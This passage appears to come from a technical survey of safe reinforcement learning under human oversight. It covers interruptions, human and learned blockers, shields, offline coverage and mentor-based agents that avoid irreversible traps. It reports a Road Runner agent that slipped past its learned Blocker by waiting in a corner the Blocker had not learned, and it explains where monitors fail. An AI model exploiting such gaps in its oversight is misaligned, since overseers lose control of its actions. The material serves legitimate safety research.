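| Chance that an interruption fails | Exploration rate ε | Failed interruptions in 1 million visits | Trials of the low-rated action in 1 million visits | Trials in an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 1/√n | About 2,000 | About 7 | Unlimited |
| 1/n^0.9 | 1/n^0.1 | About 30 | About 7 | Unlimited |
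| 1/n | 1/√n | About 14 | About 1.3 | About 1.3 |
| 0 | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Orseau and Armstrong asked whether the probability of interruption could approach 1 faster without losing the convergence guarantee. The second row shows that, by their argument, it can if exploration fades more slowly, but the agent then still proposes a random action about 25% of the time on the millionth visit.

The 1/n schedule in the third row also affects high and low estimates differently. The agent takes its highest-rated action nearly every time an interruption fails. Because the sum of 1/n is infinite, it keeps testing actions that look good and eventually discovers if they are bad. It stops testing actions that look bad, so it may never discover that one of them is good.

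Orseau and Armstrong also gave a schedule that depends only on t, the number of steps so far, and doesn't require counting visits to each state. The probability of exploring and the probability that an interruption fails both shrink as 1/log t. If both constants are 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail after a million steps.

These failures do little harm if the worst outcome is a wet robot. If the overseer is there to prevent injuries, 2,000 failures are far too many to accept for seven trials. Such rare trials also weaken finite-time bounds. Where a single mistake is irreversible, the agent needs to learn about it some other way, for example from a mentor.

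### Trial without Error

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents without allowing a single catastrophic action, which they defined as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The penalty gave the agent information about the blocked action without the action being carried out.

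Two of the researchers acted as overseers for 4.5 hours. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseers' decisions. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

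Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the human and then the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalties but were free to act. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers counted how often the protected Pong agent still attempted a catastrophic action after mastering the game, and found that it did so about once in 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers both switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action. While learning continued, the probability the agent assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The researchers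 concluded that the network kept forgetting how bad the action was and had to relearn it. A table would not forget this way, because its entries change only when the agent updates them.

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed. In this game, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The Blocker had learned from 20,000 frames collected early in training, and the corner looked unlike other positions. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in those frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

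The method also requires a lot of labour. Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's time by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But an agent that behaves well most of the time gives the overseer few chances to show what the Blocker should block. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. The researchers estimated that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would need at least a year of watching, and concluded that their implementation would not scale.

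Researchers are still trying to reduce this labour. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot system in which a learned intervention agent decides when to step in, how to correct the robot and when to hand back control. Unlike the Blocker, this agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, and a person can still take over as a backstop.

### What value to give a blocked action

If the log records only executed actions, a blocked action keeps its starting value, like fetching behind the locked warehouse door, and this can distort the estimates for other actions. Suppose a robot can drive to a loading bay, where the overseer never lets it use the forklift. The best permitted action there is worth 1, but the programmer initialized the forklift's value to 10. Q-learning's target uses the highest value in the next state, so with γ = 0.9 driving to the bay appears to be worth 9 when it is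 really worth 0.9. The robot keeps driving to the bay for a reward it can never collect, and further experience doesn't correct the error. A neural network can make the same mistake even if the programmer doesn't set a high starting value, because it extrapolates the forklift's value from actions the robot has tried.

The simplest repair is to remove the blocked action from the target as well as from the agent's choices. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* with a shield, a program that enforces a safety rule. They computed the shield in advance from the rule and a rough model of the environment. In one version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step. This amounts to a new MDP without the unsafe actions, so the agent needs to try only the remaining ones. Q-learning then converges to the values of the best policy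 that the shield permits.

In a second version, the agent proposes actions and the shield replaces the unsafe ones. Convergence then requires the shield to choose replacements by a fixed rule. In both versions, the agent must be able to observe any information stored in the shield that affects the shield's decisions.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. The inflow can reach 2 litres per second, and once the valve opens it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The agent never learns what would happen if it did, but it doesn't need that information to find an optimal policy. Q-learning and Sarsa found one both with and without the shield, but much sooner with it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a grid with lava. Shielded agents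 earned high rewards early with few accidents, while an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

Another repair is to give every blocked action a fixed low value. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, set this value to zero and proved that the resulting Bellman operator is a contraction whose fixed point gives the best values attainable with the permitted actions. When the agent proposes a blocked action, their algorithm moves that action's estimated value towards zero without executing the action. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so that zero cannot exceed the value of any permitted action. In a task where every step has a negative reward, the same rule could give blocked actions the highest values.

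Both repairs depend on the shield blocking the right actions. As *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes, errors in a shield can rule out actions that are both safe and optimal. A shield that learns from experience also needs coverage of its own. In one version of RECREG, the shield estimates the environment's transition probabilities from data. Its safety guarantee requires a number of visits to every state-action pair that grows as

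(H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which danger must show up, ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 100 states, the first two factors alone come to 100 million visits per pair. The pairs include the dangerous ones that the shield exists to prevent.

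A second version of RECREG estimates the risk of each action directly from executed actions. When an early error makes this shield block a safe action, the risk estimate for that action can improve only if the backup policy takes it. Goodall and Belardinelli's convergence theorem rules out this problem by assuming that the step sizes for every table add up to infinity, which requires that the risk estimates also be updated infinitely often.

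*ProSh* (2025) shows that if a shield's learned values are off by at most Δ, the shielded policy's expected total cost can exceed its limit by at most 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ_c), where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, this bound is 1.02. Δ is the largest error over all state-action pairs, so a large error on a single pair that the agent has rarely tried can weaken the guarantee for the whole policy.

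### When someone lifts the block

A gap that was harmless during training can become harmful when the shield is removed. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of Snake, with a shield that blocked moves that risked a collision. Some agents trained with an "informed" shield, which also gave them a penalty of 100 for each blocked action. The table covers the experiment whose rewards encouraged the most risk-taking, and shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training.

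| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 925 |

How the agent had trained made little difference when the shield was on, but when it was off, the agent that had never experienced a collision did worst. The penalties helped, but did not fully replace experiencing collisions. The paper suggests that this is because the shield penalizes a move that could lead to a collision later, rather than the move that directly causes one, which makes it harder to learn to avoid collisions.

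*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found the opposite. Agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes still did better than unshielded agents after the shield was removed. Rewards were rare in these tasks, and the shield had helped the agents find them. The benefit was greater when the researchers phased the shield out by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. Like Orseau and Armstrong's failed interruptions, a gradual phase-out gives the agent some experience of the blocked actions while protection continues. The two results are compatible if the Snake agents mainly needed to learn what to avoid, while the agents in this study mainly needed to find the goal.

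Blocking actions can keep an agent from learning about them even when they are not dangerous. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied a strategy game in which most possible commands are invalid, such as an order to a unit that does not exist. A mask set the probability of many of these commands to almost zero. Huang and Ontañón proved that the usual update is still a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, but it gives the scores of masked actions a gradient of zero, so the agent never learns to avoid them.

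With the mask on, agents earned the full return of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that were penalized for invalid commands instead could also reach 40 on the smallest map, but earned no more than 1 on the other three. Masking made the task learnable on large maps, but the trained policy depended on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest, because the agents wasted turns on invalid commands.

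### Learning from data that cover only a good policy

Offline reinforcement learning gives a more precise account of which gaps matter. An offline learner receives a fixed set of data and cannot try anything itself, so every gap is permanent. Its guarantees depend on a number called the coverage coefficient. For a policy π, let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that π would spend taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

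C = max d(s, a)/μ(s, a)

The maximum runs over all pairs that π uses. If π would take an action half the time but that action makes up only 5% of the data, C is at least 10. If π would take an action that the overseer always blocked, C is infinite.

A learner that picks the policy with the highest average reward in its data needs enough data on every policy it might choose, including bad ones. Suppose a log contains 999 sorting jobs with an average reward of 0.6 and one fetching trip with a reward of 1. If the true average reward for fetching is 0.5, the learner will still choose fetching because of that one lucky trip.

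Pessimism avoids this by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate and choosing the action with the highest result. For an action with k trials, the margin can be b/√k. With rewards between 0 and 1 and b = 2, the average of k independent trials is within this margin of the true mean more than 99.9% of the time. Sorting scores 0.6 − 2/√999, or about 0.54, and fetching scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the learner chooses sorting.

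A short argument shows why covering one good policy is enough. Consider a single decision, and suppose all the margins hold. The true value of the chosen action is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the pessimistic score of any other action. That score is at most 2b/√k below the other action's true value. If a good policy always takes an action that appears N/C times in N records, the learner therefore does worse than this policy by at most

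2b √(C/N)

This bound contains the coverage of the good policy only. The data may say nothing about all the other actions.

In an MDP, the margins add up along the path the good policy would follow. If that policy is deterministic, the bound becomes roughly (2b/(1 − γ)) √(|S|C/N), where b must now also allow for uncertainty about later rewards. If the data cover an optimal policy, the learner's loss goes to zero as N grows. If they cover only a fairly good policy, the learner is guaranteed to do about as well as that policy. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to Q∗, because many entries in the Q-table may stay wrong, but it is often all a designer needs. If an overseer blocks only bad actions, C stays finite for the best policy and the resulting gap in the data is harmless.

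No algorithm can make up for missing coverage. Suppose sorting is known to be worth 0.5, and the overseer always blocks a second action, which is worth 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The data are identical in both worlds, so a learner must choose the second action with the same probability p in each. It loses 0.5(1 − p) on average in the first world and 0.5p in the second, and one of these losses is always at least 0.25, however much data of this kind the learner has. A pessimistic learner sets p to 0, so it never does worse than sorting but misses the second action when that action is better.

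Thin coverage slows learning but does not prevent it. Distinguishing two actions whose values differ by a small amount x takes on the order of 1/x² trials of the uncertain one. If that action makes up a share 1/C of the data, the learner needs about C/x² records in total. The pessimistic bound above depends on C and x in the same way, so for a single decision no method can improve on it much in the worst case. Coefficients similar to C appear in the theory of learning from human preferences, where the data are comparisons between outputs.

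Pessimism is well suited to a fixed dataset, but when an agent is still collecting data, it can prevent the agent from filling gaps in that data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied shields that they recompute as the agent learns. In their example, the data so far show that an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. A pessimistic shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. If the true risk is 12%, this is a mistake, but the agent can no longer gather the data that would reveal it. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, so the agent can learn how risky it is. If the true risk is 28%, the agent will have run that risk every time it tried the action.

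## Learning with a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

An optimistic shield lets an agent take a risk to find out how large it is, but this only works if the agent can carry on after a bad outcome. A robot that drives off a pier cannot try again. Theorists call a state like this a trap, meaning that no later behaviour can make up for the loss of entering it.

### What a trap does to the theorems

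*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example. In the agent's first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while action b leads to a second state where the reward is 0 forever. In another possible environment, a and b swap roles. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, whichever action it takes first will trap it in the zero-reward state in one of the two. There, its regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, grows by 1 at every step. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that its average regret per step shrinks to zero in both environments.

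The exploration rules behind the earlier theorems lead the agent into the trap even when its estimates already favour the safe action. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/n on the nth step, as the GLIE condition for Sarsa allows, and chooses between the two actions at random when it explores. The chance that it is still out of the trap after a million steps is about 1 in 1,800, and in an endless run it is zero. Once trapped, the agent never returns to the first state, so its estimates for that state stop improving.

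Most theorems avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that someone regularly resets it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way to avoid it, which is to judge the agent only against the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in a trap counts as performing optimally, because nothing it could do would be better.

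### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

Even that lenient standard is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents whose policy's value approaches the best value attainable from their current position. The guarantee must hold in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This class is far broader than finite MDPs and includes environments that change over time or depend on the whole past.

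Cohen and colleagues' argument starts from an agent that tries some course of action only finitely often, say seven times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eighth try. In that environment, never making the eighth try would be a permanent and serious mistake. An agent with the guarantee must therefore make the eighth try and, by the same reasoning, the ninth, and so on. They call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

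Suppose some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least 1% each time it is tried. The chance of surviving 500 tries is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can avoid destruction forever only if the opportunity stops recurring. By the theorem, then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. The word fits less well if a reliable overseer has blocked the agent's access to the danger.

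The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent already earning them would have no reason to explore. It also applies only to agents that have the guarantee. An agent that maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. After a failed trial at step 100, the agent believes there is a 1 in 103 chance that the second action will ever give a reward. With γ = 0.9, another trial would sacrifice a tenth of the value of playing safe for at most a 1 in 103 chance of doubling that value. The agent therefore stops trying and stays alive, though it may miss the larger reward.

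Cohen and colleagues proposed the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and this probability goes to zero because there is only a finite amount to learn. In a 10 × 10 grid with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The proof covers only Mentee's exploration, so a wrong prediction could still lead it into a trap while it pursues reward.

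### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for a similar arrangement in finite MDPs. In each round, the agent either acts or lets an advisor act in its place and observes what the advisor does. The advisor can be mediocre, but it must never take an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, and it must take an optimal action with probability above some ε.

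The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. From time to time it picks one at random, with probability proportional to its current belief in that hypothesis, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action in the same state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it; otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

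This rule limits the number of delegations because the agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, and watching the advisor helps the agent tell them apart. Each delegation yields some minimum amount of information on average, and the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very improbable, so there is a small chance that it drops the true one and loses its protection.

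Kosoy's bounds depend on the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter. Regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of the horizon. With high probability, the number of delegations grows at most as the 1/4 power. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the horizon grows 100-fold, but the regret bound grows only about 32-fold and the delegation bound about threefold. The agent can eventually perform much better than its advisor, but its designer must tune it in advance for a particular γ, and the bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

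The assumption about the advisor rules out even accidental unsafe actions. Because the agent treats anything the advisor would ever do as safe, a single bad demonstration can make it treat an action that leads into a trap as safe.

### A pessimistic agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to finite MDPs. Its agent assigns probabilities to a countable set of world-models, which must include the true one. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. With β = 0.95, the models it ignores have a total probability below 5%.

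Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs a mentor. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the value of following that mentor. It asks if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter gave no rate of convergence for either result.

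The safety theorem, which has a short proof, shows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't need to define the event or even think of it.

Let μ be the true world-model and E some event, such as a chemical spill. Let μ_E be a model that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so evidence cannot change the ratio c of μ_E's weight to μ's. For example, if μ_E starts with a tenth of the weight of μ, it still has a tenth just before E happens.

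The weight of μ itself rarely falls far when the observations come from μ. In that case, the reciprocal of the weight behaves like the price of an asset in a fair market, which does not rise on average. The chance that such a price ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k, because otherwise a trader could buy the asset, sell it if the price rose k-fold, and make a profit on average. So the chance that the weight of μ ever falls to 1/k of its starting value w is at most 1/k.

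Suppose the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β. The models the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β, so μ_E cannot be one of them. Any plan that begins by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it, and if none does, the agent asks the mentor. Either way, the agent does not cause E. Putting the steps together, the probability that it ever does so first is at most

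(1 − β)/(c w)

If w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, keeping this below 1% requires β = 0.99999. A rich set of models gives each one far less weight, so β must be even closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act for a long time first.

The theorem protects against novelty in general, so the mentor must also be the first to do anything new and useful. It covers only events that a computer can recognize within the limits that define the agent's set of models, because μ_E must belong to that set. Running the agent also takes far too much computation unless the models are very simple.

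In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtained similar caution with a simpler method. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes rewards could be as low as −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, trying something new, in its view, risks a large loss for a small gain. If L = 100, raising a steady reward from 0.9 to 1 is not worth even a 0.1% chance of receiving −100 forever. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer.

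This agent can have several mentors. For any small x > 0, its prospects fall noticeably short of the best mentor's on fewer than about T^(2/3+x) of the first T steps. A larger L makes the agent more cautious, but the bound on the shortfall grows roughly with L². Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that a sufficiently simple event never occurs for the first time while the agent is acting for itself.

The mentor's help becomes rare only slowly. Random handovers to the mentor begin with probability t^(−1/3) at step t and last ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. At γ = 0.9, the mentor is in charge about 19% of the time around the millionth step. At γ = 0.99, the mentor is in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth step and still about 26% around the billionth.

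### Asking in unfamiliar situations

These performance results for Mentee, the pessimistic agent and the handcuffed agent measure the agent from its current position, so they do not count what it loses by falling into a trap. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) made avoiding such traps the whole objective in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action avoids catastrophe with some probability that the agent never observes. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps safely, minus the agent's.

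The agent has to infer from past advice what is safe now. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalization. If x and x′ are two situations, following in x the advice given for x′ may change the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them. (This L has nothing to do with the penalty above.)

Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps, T, grows if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. For example, suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and averages 1 in 40,000. Advice about one section doesn't help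 in the next. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must therefore guess in at least 9,000 sections. Over a million steps, it will choose the risky action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who always takes the safe action is certain to avoid it.

The analysis therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions, partly by querying the mentor at random times. Before acting on a prediction, it searches for an earlier situation within a threshold distance in which the mentor recommended the same action, and it queries the mentor if there is none. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and the distance check limits how much each one adds to the risk of catastrophe. For example, if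 L = 1 and the threshold is 0.001, 50 wrong predictions add at most 0.05 to the total risk. With a threshold that shrinks as T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor go to zero.

Later work by Plaut and colleagues extends this to MDPs with traps, where the agent must also earn reward. It measures loss as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap adds to the loss at every later step. If the agent's total added risk of going irreversibly wrong is R, and going wrong reduces reward by at most 1 per step, the expected loss over T steps is at most about T × R. If an algorithm makes R go to zero, the average loss per step does too.

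For situations described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, over a million steps the agent asks on about 3% of steps for n = 1, 10% for n = 2 and 53% for n = 10. The share rises quickly because the agent must ask at points spread throughout the space. At a spacing of 0.001, covering a line of length 1 takes about 1,000 points, and covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes about a billion. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

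### What the guarantees ask of the mentor

In every case below, the agent's own rules determine when it asks the mentor for help. "Share" means the proportion of steps on which the mentor acts or advises.

| Agent | What the mentor must be like | What lets the agent generalize | Performance guarantee | Help over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never loses long-run value; sometimes acts optimally | Finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Near the optimum for long horizons | Number grows as the 1/4 power of the horizon |
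| Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | Safe to explore with | Countable set of models that includes the truth | At least the mentor's level in the limit | Share goes to zero, no rate |
| Cohen and Hutter | Does not cause the catastrophe | Countable set of models that includes the truth | At least the mentor's level in the limit | Share goes to zero, no rate |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | At least one available at any time; none causes the catastrophe | Countable set of models that includes the truth | Near the best mentor on most steps | Random handovers start with probability t^(−1/3) |
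| Plaut and colleagues (catastrophe only) | Fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Advice carries over to similar situations | Nearly as safe as the mentor | About T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions |
| Plaut and colleagues (MDPs with traps) | Fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Advice carries over to similar situations | Nearly the mentor's total reward | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions |

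The last two results allow for a mentor who sometimes causes a catastrophe, but they guarantee only that the agent does about as well as the mentor. If a surgeon makes a fatal error in 2% of long runs, an agent that learns from the surgeon may make one slightly more often. Kosoy's theorem does not apply to such a mentor.

All six assume that the mentor answers at once. An earlier practical system, described in *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they could not leave unaided, such as after pushing an object off the table, and to ask for help if they entered one. This reduces the need for constant monitoring, but it suits only mistakes that a person can fix afterwards.

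Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removed the mentor. For each input, their agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the reward for abstaining is 0. They assume that similar inputs bring similar rewards and that the existing policy works well on one known, familiar input. The agent experiments only within a trusted region around that input, and stops experimenting wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero.

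They also proved that caution is necessary, because for some input distributions and reward functions, an agent that always acts on the first input has infinite expected regret. But they proved that caution has limits too. If every input is far from familiar ones, no agent can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero, because it learns nothing by abstaining. This approach doesn't need a mentor, but it does need a safe way to do nothing, which is usually available to a warehouse robot but not to a car on a motorway.

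### When the overseer decides instead

In much real oversight, a person watches the agent act and steps in when necessary. The guarantees above do not automatically cover this, because the overseer must recognize every dangerous action in time, while a mentor who answers questions needs to know only one safe action. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous even though they would never carry it out themselves.

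Suppose an agent faces 100 new situations, each with one safe action and one fatal action. If it always asks a mentor who knows the safe action, it survives. If it guesses instead, it attempts about 50 fatal actions, and even with an overseer who catches 99% of them, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving.

The bounds on how much help the agent needs also fail to carry over. They hold because the agent asks for help where it is uncertain, and each answer reduces the uncertainty. An overseer may step in where the agent already knows what to do and stay silent where it doesn't. If the agent takes silence as approval, its safety depends on the overseer noticing every danger. Oversight can still take a lot of work when interventions are few, because someone has to keep watching, as the overseers of the Atari agents found.

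Where people can reliably recognize dangerous actions, stepping in is the better method, as Cohen and colleagues say themselves, because it leaves a successful agent otherwise undisturbed. A designer can also combine the two methods by letting an overseer override an agent that asks for help. Cohen and Hutter's limit on how far the weight of the true model falls still holds if the overseer chooses actions using only what the agent has also observed, so the agent still avoids being the first to cause E on its own steps. If the overseer reacts to something the agent cannot see, the agent's beliefs may drift away from the truth. Their proof that the agent matches the mentor's performance no longer applies, because it assumes that the mentor acts only when asked.

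## When the data-collecting policy or the overseer changes over time

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, and most of the other results so far assume a fixed intervention rule. In practice, agents change their behaviour as they learn, and overseers may grow stricter, more trusting or tired. The effect on a convergence guarantee depends on what changes. If only the choice of actions changes, Q-learning still has the same target, Q∗, though it may take much longer to reach it. If the rewards or transition probabilities change, Q∗ changes too. If they change in response to the agent's policy, every improvement in the policy can change Q∗ again.

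### A changing policy in a fixed environment

Tsitsiklis's proof allows the behaviour policy to change but doesn't establish how long convergence takes. Nanda and Chen derived a finite-time bound for an agent that adjusts its policy after every step. Their agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise uses a softmax rule, which favours actions with higher estimated values and adjusts their probabilities smoothly as the estimates change. The bound requires only that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. The agent doesn't have to follow that policy, because every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability can then do the same.

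Changing the policy doesn't change Q∗ because it affects only how often the agent updates each entry. On average, an entry moves towards its Bellman target at a rate proportional to its share of the data. The fixed point is Q∗ whatever the shares are, provided none is zero. The guaranteed rate of convergence depends on the rarest state-action pair. If that pair makes up 0.1% of the data and γ = 0.9, a full step of the average update is guaranteed only to reduce the largest error to at most 1 − 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.9999 times its previous size.

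With a constant step size α, the expected squared error of the table after k steps is at most

3E²(1 − αc₁)ᵏ + c₂α + c₃α² log⁴(c₄/α)

where E is the largest error in the initial table. The constants c₁ to c₄ depend on γ, the environment and the amount of exploration. The first term is what remains of the initial guess. The other two terms are noise, which a smaller α reduces. With a suitable α, the agent needs on the order of 1/ξ² steps, ignoring logarithms, to bring the expected error down to ξ. Q-learning with a fixed policy needs the same order.

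This is hard to prove because consecutive samples are related. A robot in the kitchen will probably still be near the kitchen a moment later. If the policy is fixed, one can wait until the robot's location no longer depends on where it started, but when the policy changes at every step, there is no fixed pattern for the robot's location to settle into. Nanda and Chen used the Poisson equation, which gives each state-action pair a number h, the total amount by which starting from that pair pushes later updates away from their long-run average.

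The deviation at any step equals the current h minus the expected value of the next h. It is the sum of two differences. The first is the actual next h minus its expected value, which averages zero. The second is the current h minus the actual next h, and these differences nearly cancel when summed over many steps. The cancellation isn't exact because h depends on the policy, which changes between steps. But each update changes the table by an amount proportional to α, and the softmax rule turns a small change in the table into a small change in the policy, so the remainder stays small. The proof doesn't cover ε-greedy agents, because a small change in their estimates can switch which action they prefer. In one of Nanda and Chen's simulations, an ε-greedy agent converged anyway.

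They also showed that Q-learning can fail without their assumption. In their example, every state has only one action, every reward is 1 and γ = 0, so every true value is 1. If the agent starts where it cannot reach some state, it never updates that state's entry, and an entry that started at 0 stays wrong by 1, whatever the step sizes. This applies when the agent learns from a single unbroken run and nobody restarts it elsewhere.

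The bound on the number of samples grows sharply when exploration is weak. Let λ be the smallest probability that the random part of the agent's policy gives to any action. Let r be the number of steps after which an agent exploring under a suitable policy, and pausing half the time, could be in any state regardless of where it started. The bound's leading term is proportional to 1/λ^(4r+2), so halving λ multiplies this term by 2^(4r+2), or 1,024 when r is 2.

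This is an upper bound, and actual learning can be much faster. In Nanda and Chen's main simulation, 20 states form a ring and only one of ten actions moves the agent to the next state. Reaching the state just behind the agent takes 19 moves, so r is at least 19, and halving λ multiplies the bound by at least 2⁷⁸, or about 3 × 10²³. An agent with λ = 0.01 still converged, but more slowly than one that always acted at random.

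An overseer who overrides half of the agent's actions, always with the same replacement, halves the probability of every other action. The theorem assumes a specific exploration rule and no overseer, but if its bound carried over, this could multiply the required number of samples by 1,024 when r is 2. Overriding three quarters of the actions could multiply it by about a million. The bound most plausibly carries over when the overseer's decisions depend only on the current state, because the combined policy then changes no faster than the agent's own. An overseer who suddenly adopts a new rule breaks the smoothness that the proof relies on.

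### An overseer who reacts to the past

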